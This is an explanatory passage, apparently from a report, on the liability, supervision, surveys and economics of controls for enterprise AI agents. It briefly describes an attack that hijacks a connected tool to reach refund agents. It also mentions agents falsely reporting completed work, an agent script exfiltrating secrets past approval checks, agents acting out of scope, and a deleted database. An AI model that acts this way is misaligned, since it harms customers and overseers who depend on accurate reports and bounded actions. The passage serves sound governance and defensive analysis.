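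Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A shop whose agent agrees to a generous exchange therefore can't get out of the deal merely because no clerk approved it. The shop may have other defences, such as an obvious mistake, but to use them it needs a record of what the customer asked for and what the agent accepted.

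Some later cases concern the software's supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could sue Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' legal agent. In May 2025 the court let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a collective action. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. Such a claim depends on how rejection rates differ between groups across many applicants, so a screenshot of one decision would prove little, and an overall success rate could hide the difference.

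Having a person approve an agent's decisions may not protect a deployer. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is an automated decision under data protection law if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank whose clerks accept nearly every score an agent produces could find it hard to argue that the clerks make the decisions. Evidence that the clerks consider other information, and sometimes reach a different result because of it, would help the bank more than a list of their approvals.

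### Bank supervision in the United States

From 2011 until 2026, US examiners judged banks' models by SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies expected banks to have models validated by people independent of their developers, to keep monitoring them, and to compare their predictions with actual outcomes. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April.

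The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic models from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. General expectations on risk management still apply to banks' use of agents, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* adds that examiners can still criticise poor risk management when it is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

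PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report in June that bank examiners had started to ask about AI during routine examinations. On 4 November, OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for agents and other generative AI. It follows an executive order in calling the technology "super intelligence", but the term covers ordinary AI systems.

The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, a bank's required success rate rose with the loss from each failure. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility, the agent's permissions and the effect on customers among the factors a bank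 may consider.

Under the framework, monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, so a bank would be wise to count severe failures separately. The framework also describes assurance as evidence that controls continue to work. A report from the month of launch cannot provide that evidence a year later, particularly if the supplier has changed the model. A bank that limits its agent to payments below $500 could instead show the results of regular attempts to exceed the limit.

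None of this is a legal requirement. The OCC wrote the framework for examiners, and it sets no new expectations for banks. Nor does the OCC expect banks to assess themselves against it. But as Morrison Foerster notes, the framework shows banks what an examiner may consider. Banks therefore have notice that they may be asked who can stop a payment agent and how they would recover the money.

Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers in September. A small state-chartered bank may therefore have to produce documents that are not listed in the OCC's framework, even if it uses the same agent as a national bank.

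### Guidance and certificates

Several governments have published non-binding advice on agents. The most cautious guidance, from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and puts resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. A bank that lets an agent pay suppliers goes against this advice. That breaks no law in itself, but a court deciding whether the bank took reasonable care could consider the advice.

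The agencies also describe an attack that testing the refund agent on honest requests would not reveal. A company connects another supplier's scheduling tool to its customer-support agent without properly checking the tool's access. An attacker takes over the tool and uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The refund agent could have had a perfect success rate until then. To show that it had guarded against the attack, the company would need a list of who can reach the refund agent and a test in which someone tries to break in through a connected system.

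Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that Singapore's framework is also voluntary. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, including how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. Response times may be more useful, because a reviewer who approves a 20-page file in four seconds has not read it, while a low overrule rate may mean only that the agent performs well.

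One of IMDA's case studies comes from Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC. Its agents read tax filings, company reports and property documents, then draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. They start only when a predefined workflow calls them, and they make no decisions about the client. Staff check the figures after the agents have assessed the documents, and approve the final memo. The description of this design is useful to another bank, but the case study doesn't report how many mistakes the drafts contained.

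In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. In February 2026 it started an initiative on standards for agents, including work on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. Better identity standards would help a shop show which of its agents issued a refund and on whose authority, but not whether the refund was correct.

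Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor checks that the company assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects problems. The standard sets no success rate for agents, so two certified companies could have agents that succeed 80% and 99% of the time. The certificate gives a client some reason to expect that the company would notice and deal with a fault, but the client has to ask for test results to learn how often faults occur.

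### Vendor terms, insurance and company codes

Suppliers commonly sell AI services "as is", make the customer responsible for checking the output, and limit their own liability to about a year's fees. If a shop pays $60,000 a year for its agent and a fault in the agent leads to $200,000 of wrong refunds, the shop could recover at most $60,000 under such a limit, even if it proved that the supplier was at fault. It would bear at least $140,000 itself, and should use its own share of the loss when estimating what a failure would cost.

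IMDA advises deployers to settle security, data protection and performance guarantees in the contract, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. A performance guarantee needs a definition of failure. If a supplier promises that 99% of requests will succeed and counts any request without an error code as a success, the false claims of completion that Advani found would count towards the 99%. The shop would do better to define success as a refund that appears in the payment records and complies with its policy. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, writes that deployers cannot pass their compliance risk under the AI Act to vendors. A contract may let a bank recover some money after a fine, but the bank remains answerable to the regulator.

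Larger customers can demand to inspect a supplier's controls, and EU banks often have to. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, their contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions must include rights of access, inspection and audit. A supplier that sells the same refund agent to a shop and a bank may keep detailed records only because the bank insists on them. The shop has little to lose by asking to see those records too.

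A company cannot assume that its existing insurance covers an AI agent. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT which found that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps. There were hardly any such lawsuits in 2021, so the growth rate is a poor guide to the number of cases. The gaps in cover matter more to deployers. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

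Specialist insurance policies can make test results part of the contract. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when an AI tool performs worse than it did at first. A shop with such a policy would need to measure the tool's performance at the start and again later by the same method. Checking 300 tasks a month would not reliably reveal a fall in the success rate from 99% to 98.5%, so the shop might be unable to prove a real decline.

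An insurer might also make a shop's cover depend on a control, such as human approval of every refund above $500. If the shop had switched approval off to clear a backlog, the insurer could refuse the claim, however reliable the agent had been until then. The shop would therefore need a record showing that the control was running when the loss happened.

Company codes are the weakest of these obligations, since the company that writes one can usually change it. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), ranks human control above capability and task completion. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. A customer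 that wrote the rule about failing tasks into a contract would also have to change how it scores agents, because an agent that stops when the payment system refuses a refund would normally be counted as failing, even though it followed the code.

### One refund agent in a shop and in a bank

Suppose a US shop and a US bank use the same model to decide refunds. The shop's agent handles returned goods, and the bank's handles electronic payments that customers dispute. Each agent decides 10,000 cases a month, 99% of them correctly.

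Most of the shop's obligations come from its own returns policy and what its agent tells customers. If the 100 wrong decisions each month cost an average of $50, the shop can repay everyone affected for $5,000. It needs a way for customers to complain, a record of each conversation, and a fair estimate of the agent's success rate.

The bank must also follow Regulation E, the federal rules on electronic transfers. It generally has ten business days to investigate a reported error, or 45 days if it credits the disputed money in the meantime. When it finds no error, it must explain its findings in writing and, if the customer asks, supply the documents it relied on. Even a correct refusal breaks these rules if it comes with no explanation, so an agent could score 99% on accuracy and still leave the bank with thousands of violations.

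| Evidence | Shop | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | Enough to estimate the monthly cost of errors | Useful, but does not show that each case met the rules |
| Record of a single case | Needed when a customer complains | Needed for every refusal, with reasons and documents |
| Time taken | Matters mainly for customer service | Must meet legal deadlines in each case |
| Count of rare, severe errors | Helps set refund limits | An examiner may ask for it |
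| Proof that controls still work | An insurer or large client may ask for it | An examiner may ask for it at any time |

The obligations can reverse the choice between two agents. If one agent decides 99% of cases correctly but leaves no usable account of its reasons, and another decides 97% correctly and links every decision to the payment records and the rule it applied, the shop would probably choose the first, which makes 200 fewer mistakes a month. The bank could not let that agent refuse claims unless staff reconstructed the reasons for each refusal, so it may reasonably choose the less accurate agent and use the time saved to find its mistakes.

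If a bank in the EU let its refund agent judge customers' creditworthiness as well, that work would come under the AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027. The bank would need trained overseers and the provider's stated accuracy for creditworthiness assessments. Evidence about refunds would not count towards that accuracy.

### Documents and working safeguards

Critics complain that such rules reward documents instead of safeguards. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that examiners used SR 11-7 as a checklist and cited banks for gaps such as missing records of independent validation. The vendor gains from convincing banks that their paperwork needs attention. The complaint is still plausible, because an examiner can spot a missing validation report within minutes but may need weeks to discover that a thorough-looking one is wrong.

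The AI Act is open to similar criticism. Its first harmonised standard covers providers' quality management, while the technical standards remain unfinished. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Raposo (2026) argues that the Omnibus delayed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems without fixing them. Mills cites a European Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. If a reviewer needs five minutes to check a run and costs €60 an hour, checking 3,000 runs costs €15,000. A company could therefore spend €23,850 on documents alone, which is more than it would pay for enough checks to support a failure rate below one in 1,000.

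Defenders of documentation can reply that outsiders have no other way to judge an agent they cannot watch. Air Canada could not show that it had taken reasonable care, and under the new product liability rules a manufacturer that withholds evidence risks losing its case for doing so. Documentation also forces somebody to decide what an agent may do. A bank may discover that nobody can suspend its payment agent when it has to state who is able to.

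US regulators have partly accepted the criticism, since a bank no longer risks a citation merely for departing from the 2026 guidance. But this change does not make banks test their safeguards, and some may both follow the guidance less and test less. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. How well those tools work will depend on what examiners ask banks to show them.

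Documents are most useful when they would look different if the control had failed. A policy that requires a supervisor to approve refunds above $500 reads the same whether or not the payment system enforces it. Wu's 67 checks, which ran for months without testing anything, would also have looked fine on a list of controls. A shop could try to send an unapproved $501 refund to a test account every month and keep the payment system's response. Unless the shop falsified the record, an examiner or client could see from it in a minute whether the limit had worked.

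## Which controls organisations say they have

A shop can find out whether its refund limit works by trying to send an unapproved $501 refund every month. Surveys cover far more organisations than anyone could test this way, but they record only what respondents believe or are willing to say. Their results can look contradictory. In a poll of large US companies, 98% said they had a formal AI policy, while in a broader survey 6% said they had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents.

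### Who asked, who paid and who answered

The 6% comes from EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey that the accounting and consulting firm ran with the research company Oxford Economics. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), agents could make or approve material business decisions at 41% of the organisations, start financial transactions at 21%, and sign and execute contracts at 19%.

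The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes good practice in computer security, has run several surveys funded by companies that sell security products for agents. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) describes one that Token Security commissioned, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) describes one for Zenity, and *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) describes one for Aembit, whose software manages agents' access to other systems.

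*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of technology and security leaders that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted for the security vendor Cequence. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) presents the August results of polling by the technology news site VentureBeat of its own readers and panel members.

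The table adds four organisations that ran their own surveys. Deloitte is a consulting firm, and ISACA is a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. LangChain sells tools for building and monitoring agents, and Kiteworks sells software that controls access to sensitive data.

| Who asked | Who answered, and when | What they asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
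| EY and Oxford Economics | 1,754 senior business and government leaders; published December 2026 | Agents' authority, and controls over most or all agents | 41% let agents make or approve material decisions; 6% have monitoring, detection and recovery |
| VentureBeat | 140 readers and panel members, 53% of them final decision-makers on AI purchases; August 2026 | Changes to live systems on automated test results alone | 56% of those deploying agents allow this or are building towards it |
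| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security staff; January 2026 | What happens when an agent exceeds its scope | 38% require approval, 24% log the action, 11% block it |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security staff; September and November 2025 | Policies on the use of agents | 50% have at least partly documented one; 31% have formally adopted one |
| Baron at the CSA, for Aembit | IT and security staff; published March 2026 | Confidence in revoking an agent's access rapidly | 29% very confident, 35% moderately |
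| EMA, for Cequence | 202 technology and security leaders; published August 2026 | Time needed to detect and contain an out-of-scope action | 32% need minutes, using automation; 55% need hours and manual work |
| Deloitte | 3,235 leaders; 2026 report | Governance of agents | 21% call theirs mature |
| ISACA | Professionals in Europe; 2026 | How fast they could halt an AI system | 59% do not know |
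| LangChain | Engineers, managers and executives | Monitoring of agents | 89% have some |
| Kiteworks | Security, IT and compliance leaders | Which controls they have deployed | Purpose limits and shut-off are the least common |

### VentureBeat's one-month drop

VentureBeat asked respondents whether their organisations let changes go live without human review if automated tests approve them. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share who said this already happened for some changes, or that they were building systems to allow it within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

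The 56% consists of 32% that already allow unreviewed changes and 24% that are working towards doing so. The 32% allow them only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

Of the respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that at least once in the previous 12 months, an agent or another language-model feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers could see. This is a share of companies, so it does not measure how often releases fail.

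The July and August respondents were separate, self-selected groups, and Plumb warns that the results may not hold for the wider market. People with the final say on purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. That difference alone can't explain the drop, because the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. But the two groups could also have differed in industry, organisation size or experience with agents.

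Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 19-point drop. About 118 of the August respondents worked at organisations that deployed agents, and the whole July sample was 108 people, according to Renascence, a customer-experience firm. If both groups had been random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would be about 7 to 31 points. But the respondents chose to answer a news site's poll, so they are not a random sample and the real uncertainty is larger.

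The July figure may also have been unusually high. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) puts the June figure at two-thirds, based on 157 enterprises. If that figure also covers only organisations that deploy agents, the fall from June to August is about 11 points, which chance could explain. If it covers everyone who answered, the comparable August figure is 47%, and the fall is about 20 points.

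Two other results suggest that the mix of organisations surveyed changed, as well as their opinions. Use of OpenAI's testing tools nearly doubled in the same month, from 31% to 59%, which would be very fast for real adoption. The share reporting a failure after a passed test rose from 49% to 61%, even though the question covers 12 months and the two surveys have 11 of those months in common. August's figure leaves out organisations that do not test, which may explain part of the rise. VentureBeat's data are reasonable evidence that many companies want to keep human review, but weak evidence of how quickly they changed their minds.

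### Controls from common to rare

The next table orders controls by the highest figure available for each. Where a survey also included a stricter question, the last column gives that result. The CSA figures for permission reviews and for retiring agents come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), its full report for Token Security. The figure for written policies comes from EY's separate US poll, reported in Neely's *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (2026).

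| Control | Generous figure | Stricter figure |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 98% have a formal AI policy (EY, US) | 31% have formally adopted one for agents (CSA for Zenity) |
| Monitoring | 89% have some (LangChain) | 52% oversee most or all agents in real time (EY) |
| Separate identity for each agent | 87% require it (EMA) | 55% enforce it for all agents (EMA) |
| Human approval | 77% review at least the riskier actions (CSA for Token) | 38% require it when an agent exceeds its scope (CSA for Token) |
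| Permissions | 68% review them (CSA for Token) | 33% give agents only the access they need (EMA) |
| Shut-off | 65% could halt an agent at once (EY) | 32% can detect and contain a bad action within minutes (EMA) |
| Complete log of an agent's last 30 days | At most 54% could easily produce one (EMA) | – |
| Inventory of agents | At most 53% have a reliable one (EMA) | – |
| Formal process for retiring agents | 21% (CSA for Token) | – |
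| Automatic blocking of out-of-scope actions | 11% (CSA for Token) | – |

The ranking of the first six controls depends on how the survey question is worded. Under looser wording, the figures range from 98% down to 65%. Under stricter wording, they all lie between 31% and 55%, and the order changes. Written policy has the highest figure under the looser wording and the lowest under the stricter. These surveys therefore can't establish whether permissions are more common than shut-off.

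Comparisons within one survey are safer because the same people answered both questions. In the Token survey, 68% reviewed permissions but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. A shop that stops using a refund agent without cancelling its payment credentials leaves an unmonitored way into its payment system. EMA likewise found that many companies failed to clean up after abandoned pilots whose agents had credentials and access to live systems.

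The 11% figure may understate how many organisations block actions. The CSA's three published answers add up to 73%, which suggests that respondents chose one usual response. A company that blocks some actions and sends others to a supervisor would then appear under only one answer. The question also leaves out permissions that keep an agent from attempting such actions.

EY's 6% is low partly because it includes only organisations that have several controls, each covering most or all of their agents. If 40% of organisations had monitoring, 40% had detection and 40% had recovery, and having one didn't affect the chance of having the others, only 6.4% would have all three. The 6% therefore doesn't mean that each control is rare. It also doesn't show how many organisations could roll back an agent's changes, and there is no comparable figure for insurance.

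### A policy on paper and a control in force

Much of the disagreement between surveys arises because some ask whether a rule exists and others ask whether it is enforced. EMA asked about both and found that 55% of respondents required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while another 32% required one but didn't enforce it consistently. A survey that asked only whether the rule existed could have reported 87%.

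Confidence is an even poorer guide. In the same survey, 94% of companies were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the minimum access. Some of the others may have been right about particular agents, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them were right without limiting access.

EY (2026) describes a similar gap in its US poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers at large public companies. Although 98% had a formal policy, Neely reports that 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their systems, and 47% admitted they had bypassed governance to meet a deadline. About half of the companies using agents had not adapted their governance to them. A policy written for chatbots may not specify who can stop an agent that is paying suppliers.

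In the CSA's survey for Token Security, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, but 82% had in the past year discovered at least one they did not know about. The CSA treats these discoveries as evidence that this confidence is misplaced. However, a company that searches thoroughly will find more unknown agents than one that never looks, so some of the 82% may have better inventories than the rest.

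### How fast could they stop an agent?

Survey results differ most on shut-off. In EY's survey, 65% of respondents said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. Kiteworks found that shut-off was among the least common controls, and most of ISACA's respondents didn't know how long it would take.

Baron's results help to reconcile these figures. In them, 64% have at least moderate confidence in rapid revocation, close to EY's 65%, and 29% have strong confidence, close to the 32% in EMA's survey who could detect and contain an action within minutes. The populations differ, so the matches may be partly coincidence, but they suggest that about two-thirds of organisations believe they could stop an agent quickly, and about a third have strong grounds for that belief or strong confidence in it.

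EMA's question also covered more than EY's, because it included detecting a problem as well as stopping the agent. A company might take six hours to notice that its refund agent is issuing wrong refunds, then a minute to cancel the agent's payment credentials. It could truthfully tell EY that it can stop an agent immediately and tell EMA that it needs hours.

Even cancelling an agent's credentials can be difficult. In Baron's survey, 43% of organisations ran agents through shared service accounts and 31% ran them under a person's identity. If a refund agent shares an account with the stock system, cancelling the account stops both. A manager who has never tried cancelling an agent's credentials may overestimate how quickly the company would stop it.

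### Managers, engineers and the meaning of "agent"

EY surveyed senior leaders, while the CSA surveyed IT and security staff. This may explain some of EY's higher figures, because leaders are well placed to say what an organisation permits, and engineers to say what its software enforces. Testing this fairly would require asking both groups the same question in the same companies.

*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said that their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The respondents were describing what they believed was running. The five kinds also included predictive analytics and ordinary process automation, so the result does not apply to agents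 alone.

Dynatrace, a software company that sells monitoring tools, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. This is consistent with Vanson Bourne's result, because people may still review most of the decisions made by a system that can act without review. But few managers count decisions, and "verify" could mean anything from checking a refund against the payment records to clicking "approve". Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

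Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, while 56% cannot measure the quality of the agents' output. A company that cannot measure quality can still answer "yes" when asked whether it monitors its agents, since it may record everything they do without knowing how often they are right.

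Respondents may not agree on what an agent is. In Baron's survey, 63% said that teams in their organisation described agents inconsistently. In the same survey, 18% said they used no agents at all, but only 15% said that agents were not used in production, even though the second group should include everyone in the first. The gap is small, but it suggests that people answer such questions loosely.

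### What counts as an incident

The share of organisations reporting trouble with agents ranges from 29% to 99%, depending largely on what counts.

| What the survey counted in the past year or overall | Share |
|---|---|
| Any agent problem or near miss that needed intervention (EY) | 99% |
| An incident related to an agent (CSA for Token) | 65% |
| An agent acting outside its scope, including near misses (EMA) | 65% |
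| A security incident involving an agent (CSA for Zenity) | 47% |
| An AI incident with material negative effects (EY, US) | 36% |
| An agent acting outside its scope with measurable impact (EMA) | 29% |

EY did not ask how serious the problems were, so its 99% covers everything from a refund that a clerk corrected in time to a deleted database. More than half of EMA's 65% were near misses, according to TechInformed's breakdown. The CSA's 65% is not equivalent, because every respondent with an incident in the Token survey reported some material harm to the business. Those companies either had much more serious incidents than EMA's or counted only the incidents that caused harm.

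Like the incident databases, these surveys do not count runs. If an agent causes a problem once in 1,000 runs, a company that runs it 1,000 times a year has a 63% chance of at least one problem, and a company that runs it 5,000 times has a 99% chance. A high share of companies with incidents may therefore mean only that companies use agents a lot.

### Sponsors and their headlines

A company that sells a control benefits when a survey shows that most organisations lack it. Token Security and Zenity each paid for their survey and helped write the questions, although CSA staff analysed the answers. Their involvement affects which questions get asked and which answers appear in the headline, but it does not make the counts false.

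In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations said agents had exceeded their permissions, and 8% said agents never did. Zenity's chief executive described violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That figure is roughly the share that did not answer "never", which includes organisations where a violation may have happened once, or where nobody knew whether one had.

In the report for Aembit, only 32% of organisations could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The executive summary describes the other 68% as organisations that "cannot clearly distinguish" them, although some may have been able to do so fairly clearly. Aembit sells separate identities for agents, which would help with this problem.

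Strata, another seller of identity software, commissioned a Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) survey of 285 professionals and described the results as a "full-blown identity crisis". The CSA described them more cautiously, reporting that 18% of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. The answers also showed confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent, which makes it harder to conclude that there is a crisis.

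EY also has a commercial interest, because it sells advice on governance. It calls the combination of controls that 6% of organisations have the "agentic chain of control", and reported that 64% of those organisations named time or cost savings as a leading benefit, compared with 39% of the rest. As EconoTimes notes, the survey shows only an association, and well-managed companies may be better at both controls and savings. The 6% is also a small group, about 105 organisations.

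EY's comparison on safety also relies on organisations noticing when an agent's incorrect action takes effect. Among organisations that had seen an agent act incorrectly, 77% of those with full coverage said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. The controls may well have helped, but an organisation with poor monitoring would miss some of the actions that took effect, and could sincerely claim to have stopped them all.

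Readers can partly correct for sponsor bias by looking for results that do not help the sponsor. For example, the Token survey found that two-thirds of organisations had clear guardrails for their agents, which gives those organisations little reason to buy more. Readers can also check which respondents each percentage is based on, and look for the full range of answers behind words such as "confident" or "clearly".

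### Findings that hold up

Written rules are more common than enforced ones. EMA found this within a single group of respondents, and the surveys by EY and the CSA suggest the same, although they had different sponsors and asked different questions. The size of the gap is uncertain.

Most organisations also keep people involved in at least some decisions. Only 13% in the Token survey ran agents fully autonomously, and Dynatrace found that 13% relied solely on such agents. In a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders, sponsored by the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services, 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes (Lichtenberg, 2025). The teams interviewed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues also generally kept people involved. None of these figures measures how carefully people review the decisions.

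Harm from agents is common enough for an organisation to plan for it. At least 29% of respondents reported damage in each survey that asked about it. The surveys did not measure harm from the staff or software that agents replace, so they do not prove that agents are more dangerous.

The low figures for retiring agents and blocking actions are more tentative because both come mainly from one survey. EMA's results on abandoned pilots support the low figure for retiring agents. The evidence on blocking would be stronger if another survey let respondents choose several responses. The middle of the ranking, the speed of the drop VentureBeat reports and the link with savings EY reports are too uncertain to guide a decision.

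### Spending plans

VentureBeat also asked which area of reliability spending would grow most over the next year. In August, human review came first with 30%, followed by monitoring of live systems (26%), automated testing (21%), and safety and policy tests (11%). Another 11% expected no increase. With 140 respondents, human review's lead over monitoring is too small to be meaningful, and the answers do not show how large any budget is. The ranking was the same in July, so the growing preference for human approval did not come with an equal shift in spending plans.

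Other surveys also put monitoring near the top. In the Token survey, 29% named risk management as a priority, 28% monitoring and 19% control of permissions. Baron found that 52% wanted to see agents' actions in real time, and 45% wanted a clearer separation between agents and people. Among Vanson Bourne's managers, 47% named security, privacy and compliance as an area of heavy AI investment. This was the most common answer, although the category may include work unrelated to agents.

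Many leaders expect agents to need less approval eventually. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. In an earlier Deloitte survey, companies with better results were expanding gradually and building governance as they went, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. EY found that organisations with full control coverage were more willing to let agents act without prior approval. Of these organisations, 54% would allow it for financial transactions, compared with 33% of the others, and 46% would allow it for regulatory filings, compared with 24%.

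## Why organisations buy some controls and defer others

How much freedom a deployer should give an agent depends partly on what its controls are worth. The earlier break-even calculation can be extended to estimate this. As before, p is the success rate, B the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure. Let c be the share of errors that a control catches before they do harm, and V the cost of the control per task. Then

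net value per task = pB − (1 − p)(1 − c)L − V

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks, gains $20 from each success and loses $1,000 from each failure. The dollar amounts are invented. The catch rates come from Anthropic's test of approval prompts, in which an automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

| Control | Share of errors caught | Cost per task | Net value per task |
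|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | −$31 |
| Human reviewer | 13.6% | $2.00 | −$26 |
| Automatic check | 89% | $0.10 | +$13 |
| Both | 89.6% | $2.10 | +$12 |

The reviewer costs $2 and prevents $6.80 of expected loss per task, so hiring one is better than having no control. But even with a reviewer the agent loses money, so the deployer would do better not to use it. Once the automatic check is in place, the reviewer is no longer worth $2, because the few extra errors the reviewer catches would cost less than 30 cents per task.

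These catch rates may not apply at another company. In an online game, players missed about one threat in three, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. With a reviewer who did as well as the players, the agent in the example would gain 33 cents per task. People playing a game about threats are probably more alert than people trying to finish their work.

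Automatic checks vary at least as much. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested approval systems for coding agents on tasks where the danger was often not visible in the command itself. In one task, the agent runs an ordinary-looking script that reads a file of secrets and tries to send it out. With systems that judged only the text, harm occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% with no approval system, so the best of them prevented about a quarter of the harm. At that catch rate, the agent in the earlier example would lose about $19 per task even with the ten-cent check.

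The formula also leaves out good actions that a control wrongly blocks. In the same study, one approver blocked 61.8% of harmless commands when it could not see what they would do, and 1% when it received a report on their effects. If every wrong block ended a task that would have succeeded, these blocks would cost the deployer nearly $12 per task without the report and about 19 cents with it.

### How much to spend on protection

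Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a widely used model of how much a company should spend on security in total. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. Let A be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks. The expected loss is then vA. Spending z reduces the probability of success from v to S(z, v), so the net benefit is

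[v − S(z, v)] × A − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar prevents less expected loss than the one before. The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of the function S, they prove that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

Suppose a company faces an expected loss of $200,000, and spending $100,000 would halve the probability of a successful attack. With the simplest function in the first family, the company should spend about $41,000, or 21% of the expected loss. This lowers the sum of its spending and remaining expected loss to about $183,000. If it spent twice as much, the sum would rise to about $192,000.

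The 37% is an upper limit on spending, not a target. If the agent in the earlier example handled 10,000 tasks a month, its expected monthly loss would be $500,000, and the limit would be about $18 per task. The automatic check costs ten cents. A company that budgeted the full 37% would have to spend the rest on other things, whether or not they helped.

The ceiling also depends on assumptions that fit many agent controls poorly. The model describes a company that cares only about average losses, faces no catastrophic ones, and can buy protection in small amounts without a fixed cost. But a company can't buy a small amount of a working rollback system. If the system costs $60,000 and removes an expected loss of $100,000, it is worth buying even though it costs 60% of that loss. Other researchers have shown that relaxing one of the model's conditions can raise the best amount to spend to as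 much as 100% of the expected loss. But Gordon and Loeb note that if the fixed cost is large enough, the best choice is to spend nothing.

Under the paper's second family of functions, protecting extremely vulnerable information can cost more than it saves, which is a less obvious reason to defer a control. With one set of numbers in the paper, spending pays only if the probability of a successful attack is between about 10% and 70%. By analogy, if an agent could misuse a bank's old payment system in dozens of ways, the bank may do better to keep agents out of the system than to try to make it safe. The analogy is loose because the model concerns attackers, not agents' own mistakes.

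### Losses that other people bear

Gordon and Loeb count only the company's own losses. Suppose a control costs $5 per task and prevents $30 of expected loss per task. A deployer that bears the whole loss will buy it. If customers bear 90% of the loss, the deployer saves only $3 and has no financial reason to buy the control, although it and its customers together would be $25 better off per task.

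PocketOS's deleted database, for example, disrupted car-rental firms that had no say in how PocketOS or Railway protected it. Suppliers that limit their liability to a year's fees also have less reason to prevent large losses. The deployer in the example would buy the control if it had to pay for more than a sixth of the loss, so a law or contract could change its decision without making it pay for the whole loss. We don't know how much companies underspend on agent controls for this reason, because the surveys don't separate a company's own losses from its customers' losses.

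### Controls that arrive with the product

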